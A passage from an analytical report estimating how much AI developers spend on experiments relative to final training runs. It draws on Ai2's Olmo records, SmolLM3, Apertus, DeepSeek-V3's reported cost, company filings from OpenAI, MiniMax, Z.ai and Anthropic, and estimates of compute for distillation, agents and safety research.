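| Supervised fine-tuning | 278 | 21 | 13 |
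| Preference tuning | 65 | 1.9 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,297 | 115 | 11 |
| Total | 6,850 | 1,485 | 4.6 |

Stages with short final runs have the highest ratios. Preference tuning has a ratio of 34 but accounts for only 1 percent of development compute, while pretraining accounts for 41 percent despite having the lowest ratio. The split between pretraining and mid-training may be misleading, since some of the data-mixing experiments could have served both.

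Morrison and colleagues attribute the growth in development compute to the larger number of stages, each of which needs its own experiments. This can explain only a small part of the growth, because the ratio of development compute to final-run compute would still be 3.9 without fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Ai2's earlier development runs also included pretraining and mid-training experiments, and their ratio was about 0.7 in GPU-hours. Most of the increase must have come from Ai2 running far more experiments, relative to the final runs, on stages it had worked on before.

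They also understate the increase, at roughly 65 percent, because they mistake the earlier 50 percent for a share of total compute. Measured in energy, the overhead ratio rose more than eightfold, from 0.50 to 4.2.

Ai2 used a surprising amount of compute on experiments, given how small most of them were. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team developed the recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the 32-billion-parameter model. Pretraining the final 7-billion-parameter model took about 234,000 GPU-hours, and the pretraining experiments used twelve times as much compute. Ai2 is a research institute, so some of the experiments probably served its publications as well as the model.

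Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 H100s at $2 per GPU-hour. They note that they spent most of those 56 days applying the best recipe rather than researching it. At the same hourly rate, the development compute for the whole Olmo 3 family would cost $13.7 million.

Even those 56 days contain some experiments. For supervised fine-tuning, the team tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. Morrison and colleagues list two of these runs as final, because Ai2 merged the resulting models into one. The other two presumably count as development. Counting the whole sweep as part of the final run would make the overhead ratio slightly lower.

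Including synthetic data generation would raise the ratio further. Ai2 used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer to generate and filter training data. Hours on Frontier's AMD chips can't be added to H100-hours, but the estimated emissions can be compared because Morrison and colleagues assume the same carbon intensity throughout. Data generation emitted an estimated 675 tonnes of CO₂, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all the final runs. Counting it as part of E gives an overhead ratio of about 5.3, measured by energy.

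Morrison and colleagues take their result as support for Epoch AI's estimate that final runs are 10 to 23 percent of companies' research compute spending. The percentages agree, but theirs covers a single project, while Epoch AI's covers all of a company's research. A company whose projects looked like Olmo 3 would have a lower final-run share once its other research was included.

### Apertus and the limit of an allocation

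The Swiss project Apertus, led by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing center CSCS, gives only an upper limit on the GPU-hours it spent on experiments. For version 1.5, the team continued pretraining its existing models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on text, images and audio. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports about 2 million GPU-hours for the logged production runs. The project's supercomputer allocation was 9 million GPU-hours.

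If all the other 7 million GPU-hours went to experiments, the overhead ratio would be 3.5. The true ratio is lower because those hours also covered post-training and evaluation. The team didn't publish how the hours were divided, so the exact ratio is unknown.

The 2 million GPU-hours cover only additional training of models that already existed. *Apertus* (2025) reports that pretraining the original 70-billion-parameter model took around 6 million GPU-hours. Adding those hours to the final runs would lower the limit from 3.5 to about 0.9, but a fair comparison would then also have to include the experiments for the original version, and there is no published figure for them.

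### Why energy and GPU-hours give different ratios

The ratio in energy equals the ratio in GPU-hours multiplied by the relative power draw of the chips:

energy ratio = GPU-hour ratio × (average power in experiments / average power in final runs)

In both Ai2 records, the energy ratio is lower, so the chips drew less power during development. The difference is about 14 percent for the early OLMo models, if the LUMI explanation is right, and 8 percent for Olmo 3.

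| Project | Ratio in GPU-hours | Ratio in energy |
|---|---|---|
| Early OLMo models | about 0.7 | 0.5–0.6 |
| SmolLM3 | 0.58–0.67 | no figure |
| Olmo 3 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Apertus 1.5 | at most 3.5 | at most 3.5 |

The two limits for Apertus are the same only because Xu and colleagues assume 560 watts for every GPU-hour.

An idle GPU adds GPU-hours at the full rate but draws little power. Olmo 3's GPUs drew 620 to 649 watts in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, Morrison and colleagues found that the GPUs updating the model drew only 130 to 220 watts and sat idle about 75 percent of the time, waiting for other GPUs to generate the model's attempts at tasks. In the final run of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the GPUs updating the model accounted for 29 percent of the reinforcement learning GPU-hours but 12 percent of the energy. Development includes much more post-training than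 the final runs do, which probably explains at least part of the gap between the two ratios.

GPU-hours are the better measure for estimating how much hardware a developer needs, because a reserved chip is unavailable to others even when idle. Energy use better reflects how hard the chips worked, though it doesn't measure FLOP directly. Using energy instead of GPU-hours changes the ratio by less than a fifth in these records, which is small compared with the difference between SmolLM3 and Olmo 3.

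### What the logs miss

Unlogged time could be a bigger problem. The 6 million GPU-hours for the original Apertus model exclude failures, downtime and time spent loading the model. The team estimates that, even with a working setup, the training would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, which is nearly 50% more.

Published experiments can also understate the compute used in projects made up mostly of small runs. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to choose data mixes, includes over 7,000 small training runs and several dozen larger ones. The experiments in the paper took about 34,000 GPU-hours, but the researchers estimate that the whole project took 51,000, with about a third going to preliminary work and failed jobs.

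Missing hours distort the overhead ratio only if the logs omit a larger share of the experiments than of the final runs. If the SmolLM3 ablations had been recorded as incompletely as those in *LinMix*, and the main run in full, adding the missing hours would raise the ratio from 0.58 to about 0.79. Hugging Face counted whole days, so its error is probably smaller. Researchers have long known that idle time matters. Morrison and colleagues note that an earlier study of BLOOM, a 2022 open model with 176 billion parameters, measured the electricity the cluster used while idle as well as during training.

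Even a perfect log would leave out the experiments a team didn't need to run because someone else had published the results. All these projects built on public architectures, and Hugging Face and the Apertus team also built on their own earlier models. The largest company flagship runs use far more compute than any of these final runs, and their developers may be testing ideas that nobody has published. The records are therefore good evidence that experiments can use as much compute as the final run, or several times as much, but weaker evidence of the ratio at a large company.

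### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

The widely known training cost of DeepSeek-V3 covers only the final run. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the model in December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active on each token. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

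The figure is believable for what it covers. Pretraining used 2.664 million of the GPU-hours to process 14.8 trillion tokens, which requires about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the simple rule. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* finds that the reported GPU-hours are, if anything, high for a model of this design.

DeepSeek also stated that its figures excluded earlier research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes that sentence from the technical report. Many readers missed or ignored the exclusion. The programmer Simon Willison concluded that it was now possible to train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million, which is defensible if "train" means the final run and the recipe is already known. *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*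 went further and considered what would follow if it cost around $5 million to *build* a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4o, although building one also requires finding the recipe.

The misunderstanding may have contributed to Nvidia's loss of half a trillion dollars in market value on January 27, 2025. Lyons (2025) writes in *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* that DeepSeek's cost table played a key role in the fall, but he doesn't separate its effect from that of other news about DeepSeek.

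Some of the corrections compared the $5.6 million with the wrong figure. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* rightly points out that the $5.6 million is only part of the total cost, and puts DeepSeek's hardware spending at well over $500 million. That larger sum covers all the chips DeepSeek had ever bought, which it could use for many models over several years, so the ratio of about 90 between the two figures does not measure how much DeepSeek spent on experiments for DeepSeek-V3.

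Lambert, who worked on OLMo at Ai2, thinks the pretraining experiments for DeepSeek-V3 probably took 2 to 4 times the reported compute. If so, they took 5.6 to 11 million GPU-hours, worth $11 million to $22 million at DeepSeek's price, and the final-run share was 20 to 33 percent. His wording is slightly ambiguous, and if the 2 to 4 includes the final run, the overhead ratio is only 1 to 3.

Lambert bases this estimate on common practice at AI developers, not on records from DeepSeek. He describes thousands of runs with models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, trained on anything from the compute-optimal amount of data to 1 trillion tokens. That range is too wide to determine a total. A thousand of the smallest runs, with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens each, would use less than 4 percent as much compute as pretraining DeepSeek-V3, while a thousand of the largest would use about 13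 times as much. To reach Lambert's estimate of 2 to 4 times, DeepSeek would have needed roughly 160 to 310 of the largest runs, or more if they were smaller.

He leaves out other work that contributed to the model, such as developing the reasoning model that DeepSeek used to make synthetic data. He also leaves out post-training experiments, which can be numerous. His team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on a recipe for Tülu 3, an Ai2 post-training project. Any count of H800-hours may also miss some of DeepSeek's experiments. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* reports that DeepSeek later acknowledged using older A100 chips for early experiments with smaller models, before it moved to H800s for its reasoning model R1.

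Ai2's records are the closest thing to a check on Lambert's estimate that DeepSeek-V3 had an overhead ratio of 2 to 4. The early OLMo models, which Ai2 developed before or around the time he was writing, had a ratio of about 0.7. Olmo 3's ratio was 2.2 for pretraining alone and 3.9 with mid-training. Lambert's range is therefore plausible for DeepSeek-V3, but so is a ratio below 1.

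## Company accounts and stock-market filings

A company's accounts include the cost of every chip it rents, so they cover research that doesn't belong to any one model, which project records leave out. But accounts rarely show what a particular model cost, so outsiders have to estimate the cost of the final runs separately. Denain and Wu did this for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies that listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and compared them with OpenAI, which Epoch AI had analyzed the year before.

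### From accounts to a final-run share

Denain and Wu start with a company's spending on research compute over about a year. They list the models it released over a similar period shifted one quarter later, because a company pays to train a model some months before releasing it. They estimate the cost of each model's final training run and divide the total by the research spending. If a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they count the base model's compute only once. They leave out models that a company served to customers but didn't release publicly, which they think makes little difference.

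For most models, Denain and Wu start from an estimate of training FLOP and convert it to dollars with their cost formula. They assume Nvidia H800 chips, an MFU of 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. With values in the middle of those ranges, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs

10²⁴ / (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.23 × 3,600) × $2.12 ≈ $2.6 million

To see how far off the result could be, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. Each time, they drew one MFU and one price and applied them to all the models. This is sensible because, with separate draws for each model, overestimates for some models would tend to cancel underestimates for others, and the total would look more certain than it is. With shared draws, uncertainty about MFU and price alone gives a 90 percent interval from about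 half to about twice the central cost.

The assumptions for reinforcement learning are less clear, because the article's main text gives an MFU of 5 to 20 percent and its appendix gives 1 to 10 percent. The middles of those ranges differ by a factor of about three. If reinforcement learning made up a tenth of a model's training FLOP, using the lower range would raise the estimated cost of the final run by around 44 percent. The published shares are probably based on the appendix's range, since the appendix describes the simulation's inputs in more detail.

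The results were:

| Company | Research spending | Models released | Research compute | Final runs | Final-run share | Total multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | Q2 2024 to Q1 2025 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | Q3 2024 to Q2 2025 | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

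### OpenAI's share depends mostly on GPT-4.5

The $5 billion figure for OpenAI comes from press reports of documents that investors saw in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. According to the reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI took "multiple" to mean two, so it assumed that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI added the two together.

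Changing these assumptions has a fairly small effect on the estimates. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, total research spending was $6 billion and the final-run share was 8 percent, compared with $4 billion and 12 percent if it didn't spread the cost at all. An error of 20 percent in the projections would change these figures by about as much.

The cost of the final runs is much less certain, and about four fifths of it comes from GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had more evidence about the hardware for that model than about its FLOP, including satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona. It therefore multiplied the number of chips by the training time and the hourly price, which has the advantage that no assumption about MFU is needed. The middles of its ranges give

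63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

If the errors in the three inputs are independent, the 90 percent interval for this one model runs from about $170 million to $900 million. The other models OpenAI released in the period, including GPT-4o and the video model Sora Turbo, add roughly $90 million. OpenAI's final-run share could plausibly be from 5 to 20 percent, and its total multiplier from 5 to 19. "About 10 percent" is a reasonable summary, but the 10.4 in the table is far too precise.

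### MiniMax's video model and Z.ai's own hardware

MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video-generation model. MiniMax didn't disclose enough to calculate the model's training compute, so Denain and Wu estimate that training it cost $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They describe this as about 40 percent of MiniMax's training compute for the year, although $18 million is 56 percent of the $32 million that a 22.6 percent share implies. They think the estimate is reasonable because the Hailuo models brought in 32.7 percent of MiniMax's revenue and companies tend to spend more on training the models that earn more, but this is weak evidence for the cost of any one run.

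Excluding the Hailuo family's final runs, the final-run share falls to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. This is too low as an estimate for MiniMax's other models because the denominator still includes Hailuo's experiments. If a third of MiniMax's research compute went to video, in line with video's share of revenue, the share for everything else would be about 18 percent. Adding $51 million for Hailuo 02 to the median for the other models would bring the company-wide share to 48 percent. MiniMax probably spent less on final runs than on other research, but the evidence is weaker than for OpenAI.

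The figures for research spending also differ. In a separate breakdown of company costs, Epoch AI cites MiniMax's prospectus for $142 million of research compute in the first three quarters of 2025. Denain and Wu give $141 million for those three quarters plus the last quarter of 2024. Both can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing on research compute in that quarter. Otherwise Denain and Wu's total is too low, and their final-run share is too high by about 1.5 percentage points for the first $10 million of missing spending.

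Z.ai's $216 million covers fees paid to outside compute providers and excludes research on hardware that Z.ai owns. Denain and Wu believe that Z.ai mostly relied on rented compute. If its own machines added 20 percent to research compute, the final-run share would fall from 12.3 to about 10 percent. Uncertainty about MFU and price has a larger effect. Even if the FLOP estimates are right, the share could be anywhere from about 6 to 25 percent.

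The choice of period matters too, because Z.ai's spending was growing fast. Epoch AI's breakdown puts research compute at $183 million for the first half of 2025, which leaves only $33 million for the previous six months. If spending continued at the early 2025 rate, moving the window one quarter later would raise the total to about $290 million and cut the final-run share to 9 percent, with the same models and training costs. A lag of one quarter is a rough guess.

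### Converting the shares from dollars to FLOP

All three shares are shares of money, so lower utilization in experiments would make them larger in FLOP. Let s be the final-run share in dollars and r the useful FLOP per dollar in experiments, relative to final runs. Then

final-run share in FLOP = s / (s + r × (1 − s))

If a dollar spent on experiments buys half as many useful FLOP as a dollar spent on final runs, the final runs' share of research FLOP rises from 9.6 to 17.5 percent at OpenAI, from 12.3 to 22 percent at Z.ai and from 22.6 to 37 percent at MiniMax. If it buys a third as many, the shares are 24, 30 and 47 percent. OpenAI's final runs would make up half of its research FLOP only if a dollar of experiments bought about a tenth as many. That seems very unlikely, because OpenAI pays billions for its compute and has good reason not to leave it idle.

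Differences in utilization can therefore explain part of the gap between final runs and other research, but probably not most of it. They matter a lot when converting a share of spending into an estimate of total research FLOP, because halving r nearly halves OpenAI's multiplier.

### Anthropic's S-1

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission, usually on Form S-1. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, gave outsiders their first official accounts from a leading language-model developer. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches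 private companies, puts the figure for the third quarter alone at $9.863 billion.

This expense covers both developing models and serving them to customers. Anthropic divides its revenue by the whole expense and calls the result "compute efficiency". *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives this ratio as 2.08 for the second quarter of 2026. As Sacra points out, the expense includes more than the cost of serving customers, so the ratio doesn't measure the return on serving them and can't be used to work out a gross margin.

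Most of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers, according to an estimate in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). If everything that didn't serve customers was research, Anthropic spent at least $6 billion on research compute in six months, more than OpenAI spent on it in all of 2024.

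Earlier figures for Anthropic came from leaks. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025, or $6.8 billion in total. The official accounts provide a check on that total. Sacra gives $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Revenue for the last quarter was about $2.04 billion, and Tully reports that Anthropic earned a little under 70 cents for each dollar of compute in that quarter, which implies about $3 billion more in spending. The full-year total was therefore around $7.4 billion, about 8 or 9 percent above the leaked figures. This is close enough to give some confidence in the leaks, but it doesn't test the split between training and serving.

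Even an exact split would not reveal how much Anthropic spends on final runs. The other three companies illustrate this:

| Company | Research as a share of all compute spending | Final runs as a share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 95% | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | 79% | 22.6% |
| OpenAI | 74% | 9.6% |

The first column compares compute used for research with compute used for serving customers. For Z.ai and MiniMax, the two columns cover slightly different periods. Z.ai devoted nearly all its compute to research, and OpenAI about three quarters, yet their final-run shares are similar. If Anthropic spent $6 billion on research compute in the first half of 2026, final runs would have cost $600 million at a share of 10 percent, or $1.4 billion at 23 percent. Choosing between those figures would require an independent estimate of the FLOP or GPU-hours used to train its Claude models.

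Anthropic's accounts are good evidence that spending can be a misleading measure of compute. In an amendment filed on November 2, Anthropic reported spending $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic wrote that this costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, but Rijo doesn't give the difference in price. Spending rose by 77 percent from the second quarter to the third, but if short-term compute cost twice as much and Anthropic used none in the second quarter, the amount of compute would have risen by only about a third.

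A difference like that could also distort a final-run share. If a company trained its flagship on chips it had reserved years ahead, and rented more at short notice and a higher price for experiments, experiments would take a larger share of the money than of the chips. The reverse could also happen.

Anthropic has signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of that total falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. These commitments are the largest numbers in the filings, but they don't help measure research spending to date because the payments are due in future years and the capacity will serve customers as well as research.

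Denain and Wu had hoped that stock-market filings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would allow more comparisons of this kind. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, listed in June 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that OpenAI had also filed by then but is now likely to list in 2027. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that the companies selling compute to Anthropic disclose those sales in their own filings. Such filings can show how much compute a developer buys, but the final runs would still have to be estimated. That estimate is the harder half of the calculation, and it is why OpenAI's and MiniMax's shares were so uncertain.

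### Do followers need fewer experiments?

A company at the frontier has to try many ideas to find the few that work at scale, while one some distance behind can read the papers, pick up rumors, hire people who know the leaders' methods, or study how the leading models behave. Even knowing that something is possible can shorten the search considerably. Denain and Wu reason that followers should therefore be able to skip many experiments and put more of their research compute into final runs.

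MiniMax fits this prediction, with a final-run share more than twice OpenAI's. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, which would have given it a way to learn from a leader. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. The comparison is very weak evidence either way, because it covers only three companies and their error ranges overlap widely. Denain and Wu call their evidence inconclusive. The gap between MiniMax and the others also shrinks or disappears if the cost of Hailuo 02 is near the bottom of its range.

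There is better evidence that followers can copy results quickly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several other developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, which was the first. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

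The tenfold difference between R1 and o1 is in final-run compute, so it doesn't show how many experiments either company needed. The same article argues that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so learning from others hasn't come close to replacing their own research. It also notes that leaders learn from followers, especially when followers publish their models and methods. If an idea saves leaders and followers the same experiments, it doesn't make them differ in the share of compute they spend on final runs.

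Training on the outputs of a stronger model, commonly called *distillation*, is the most promising way for a follower to save. It can be remarkably cheap. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1 into a smaller model. For a student with 32 billion parameters, the simple rule gives

6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10⁹ ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

which costs about $2,000 at the central values used earlier. A developer could try a hundred versions of the training data for $200,000, if it already had a base model and the outputs to train on. It would also avoid much of the trial and error needed to teach a model to reason from scratch.

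In Epoch AI's comparison, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 72.6 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 79.8 percent for R1 itself. The drop was much larger for small distilled models, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 percent. MiniMax may have had far more training material than was used for these models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, or about 7,700 per exchange.

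There are several reasons to doubt that distillation removes most of the need for experiments:

- Distilled models can do well on the benchmarks their developers had in mind and worse elsewhere, so the developer still has to find out where the model is weak.
- A leading company can keep its best models private or offer them only to selected customers.
- To get strong reasoning across many kinds of task, a developer probably still needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own, as Lambert has argued.

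Olmo 3 supports the last of these points. Ai2 used distillation to develop it, yet the reinforcement learning experiments still took about 11 times as many GPU-hours as the final reinforcement learning runs. Ai2 was building on much published work and would count as a follower. Olmo 3's final-run share of 18 percent covers one family of models rather than a whole company's research, but it does not suggest that followers can do without experiments.

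The final-run share is also a poor test of whether followers save compute, because copying can reduce the compute needed for both experiments and final runs. Suppose a leader uses 90 units of compute on experiments and 10 on final runs. A follower that halves only its experiment compute has a final-run share of 18 percent. If it also halves its final-run compute, by distilling or by using a more efficient recipe, its share returns to 10 percent, even though it uses half as much compute as the leader. Z.ai could therefore have saved a great deal of compute by learning from others and still have a share like OpenAI's.

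A fairer test would compare what two companies spent in total to reach the same level of ability. In the periods Denain and Wu studied, MiniMax and Z.ai together spent $357 million on research compute, less than the central estimate for GPT-4.5's final training run alone. Some of that difference must come from borrowed ideas and some from training smaller, less capable models, but we can't tell from the accounts how much each contributed.

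## What fills the rest of research compute

If a company's scaling ladder uses 1 percent as much compute as its flagship run, and that run uses 10 percent of all research compute, the ladder uses 0.1 percent of the total. Other work uses the remaining 89.9 percent.

Outsiders have to piece together what that other work is. Open projects show how much compute some uses take, and simple arithmetic puts rough limits on others. Estimates for whole companies tend to be coarser. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), for example, covers how much compute OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI each use for research and development (R&D) and for *inference* (running models they have already trained).

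### Ablations, rehearsals and failures

The best evidence is for ablations. Hugging Face's ablations for SmolLM3 took 42 percent as many GPU-hours as the main run. Ai2's pretraining and mid-training experiments for Olmo 3, including ablations, took 3.5 times as many GPU-hours as all the final runs together.

Small ablations can't account for the rest of a large company's research compute, though. Ten thousand copies of Hugging Face's standard ablation would use 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 7 percent of the pretraining compute of Llama 3's flagship. If ablations account for much of a large company's research compute, many of them must be far bigger than Hugging Face's. For example, a hundred ablations at 1 percent of the flagship's compute each would together use as much compute as the flagship run.

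Derisking runs use a lot of compute because they have to be fairly close to full scale to be useful. If a run keeps the flagship's ratio of tokens to parameters, its compute grows with the square of the model's size. A run at a tenth of the flagship's size uses 1 percent of the flagship's compute, one at a third uses 11 percent and one at half uses 25 percent. All three together would use 37 percent, about 70 times the share that Meta used for the Llama 3 ladder.

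For the largest models, the evidence for such rehearsals is mostly testimony. In a conversation OpenAI published in April 2025, Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, recalled that the project had begun about two years earlier and included large derisking runs to prepare for the final one. "Large" could mean 1 percent of the final run or 25 percent. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* recounts a discussion with Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, and describes the team's work as reducing uncertainty before the company commits the compute. People who run such teams have some interest in presenting their work as careful. Their accounts are still good evidence that developers test their plans before a flagship run, but we can't infer much from them about how much compute the tests use.

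Failures can use a lot of compute even in a small project. Hugging Face used 17 percent as many GPU-hours on a restart and debugging as on the main SmolLM3 run. Unreleased models also add to research compute. At Ai2, the six early OLMo models kept for internal use took 10 percent as much energy as the released ones. If a large company trains a flagship model and then shelves it, the entire run is added to its other research compute. Denain and Wu counted only released models as final runs, so a shelved flagship would lower the final-run share in their estimates.

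### Synthetic data, reinforcement learning and evaluation

For Olmo 3, synthetic data caused about 4 percent more emissions than all the final runs. A rough formula shows how that can happen. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, a third of the 6 that training takes. Suppose a fraction f of the flagship's training tokens are synthetic, and the developer keeps a fraction k of the tokens it generates. If it uses each kept token once, then

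generation compute / flagship compute ≈ (generator's parameters / flagship's parameters) × f / (3k)

If the generator is as large as the flagship and f is 30 percent, generation takes 10 percent of the flagship run's compute when the developer keeps every token. If the developer discards nine out of ten tokens, generation takes as much compute as the flagship run. A smaller generator needs proportionally less compute. The formula leaves out the compute for reading prompts and judging the results, which can be substantial when the filter is a large model.

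Olmo 3's reinforcement learning experiments took 87 percent as many GPU-hours as all its final runs together, and 11 times as many as its final reinforcement learning runs alone. The first ratio is safer to apply to other models. Reinforcement learning was a small part of Olmo 3's final runs, but the main reinforcement learning run for Reflection's Beam took about 1.7 times as many GPU-hours as pretraining. If Reflection had used 11 times as much compute on experiments as on that run, the experiments would have taken seven times as much compute as the whole flagship run. It's more likely that the second ratio falls as the final reinforcement learning run gets longer.

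Evaluation could take a negligible or substantial amount of compute, depending on what the developer tests. In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a flagship on 15 trillion tokens and evaluates it 1,000 times during and after training. If each round of tests takes 100 million tokens, evaluation adds only 0.2 percent to the training compute, since processing a token in a test takes about a third as much compute as training on it. Tests of long tasks take much more compute, because an agent may write and read millions of tokens for each one. At 10 billion tokens per round, the same schedule adds 22 percent, though the developer can reduce this a lot by running the long tests less often.

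### AI agents doing research

A developer that uses a research agent needs compute to run both the model behind the agent and the experiments the agent starts.

Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of figures that Anthropic published in September 2026, reports that about 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's most-used internal platform. If each agent kept one chip busy all year at $2 an hour, running them would cost about $530 million. Anthropic probably spent at least $6 billion on research compute in the first half of 2026, so at that rate the agents would account for around 4 percent of a year's spending, or less. One chip per agent is a guess and probably a high one, since a server handles many requests at once, but the count covers only one platform.

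The experiments could add much more. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labor here includes both human and AI work. If AI doubles the amount of labor while research compute stays the same, progress becomes 46 percent faster. Doubling both labor and research compute makes progress twice as fast. Doubling labor also makes each additional chip 46 percent more valuable for research, because researchers have more good ideas to test. A company with capable agents therefore has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments.

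Tadepalli applies this to an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that AI itself caused 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. He puts AI's share below half after accounting for the extra compute that Anthropic would have had reason to buy. He infers this from the company's incentives rather than from records of what the agents ran, so his argument is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

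METR had much better access than most outsiders, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. A detailed breakdown of research compute would plausibly be sensitive for the same reason, since it would show competitors which lines of research Anthropic considers worth the money.

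### Idle chips

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) defines idle compute as chips that are off or not in use. This includes spare chips kept ready to replace broken ones, downtime, and new racks the company has not started using.

New racks that are not yet in use could hold a sizable share of a fast-growing company's chips. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023. If the number of chips grew at that rate and each new chip sat unused for its first month, about 11 percent of the company's chips would be idle at any time. A two-week delay would leave about 5 percent idle. Spending is an imperfect guide to the number of chips, and a company that rents may not have to pay until the chips are ready.

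Chips can also sit idle during a job, as some of Ai2's did while waiting for others in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. Dean and Larsen's definition of idle compute would presumably exclude that waiting because a job had already reserved the chips, so it would count as research even though the chips did little useful arithmetic.

### Anthropic's measurements from July 2026

Anthropic has published a partial breakdown of its own. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers track how much AI research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they allocate compute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as saying it included compute allocation because compute is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research.

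Anthropic sampled its compute use from July 13 to July 20, 2026. About 6 percent of the compute it used for AI R&D went to safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Safety research had a larger share, about 12 percent, in the part of AI R&D that AI drives.

Together, these figures limit how much of the compute AI-driven work could have taken. If AI-driven work took a fraction a of all research compute, its safety part took 0.12a, which can't exceed the 0.06 for all safety research. AI-driven work therefore took at most about half of Anthropic's research compute that week. The true fraction was probably lower, because it would be half only if humans led no safety research. If safety's share of the remaining research was 3 percent, for example, AI-driven work took a third.

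Anthropic calls its safety figures conservative because they leave out work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute for running safety classifiers, which check for misuse. It also warned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so a small share of compute doesn't necessarily mean a small effort. If the 6 percent share held for the whole first half of 2026 and every chip cost the same, Anthropic spent at least $360 million on compute for safety research in those six months, nearly as much as the central estimate for GPT-4.5's final training run.

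The overhead ratio can't be calculated from Anthropic's categories because they combine ladders, ablations, rehearsals and final runs. The 94 percent of research compute outside safety could consist of 10 percentage points of final runs and 84 of experiments, or the reverse.

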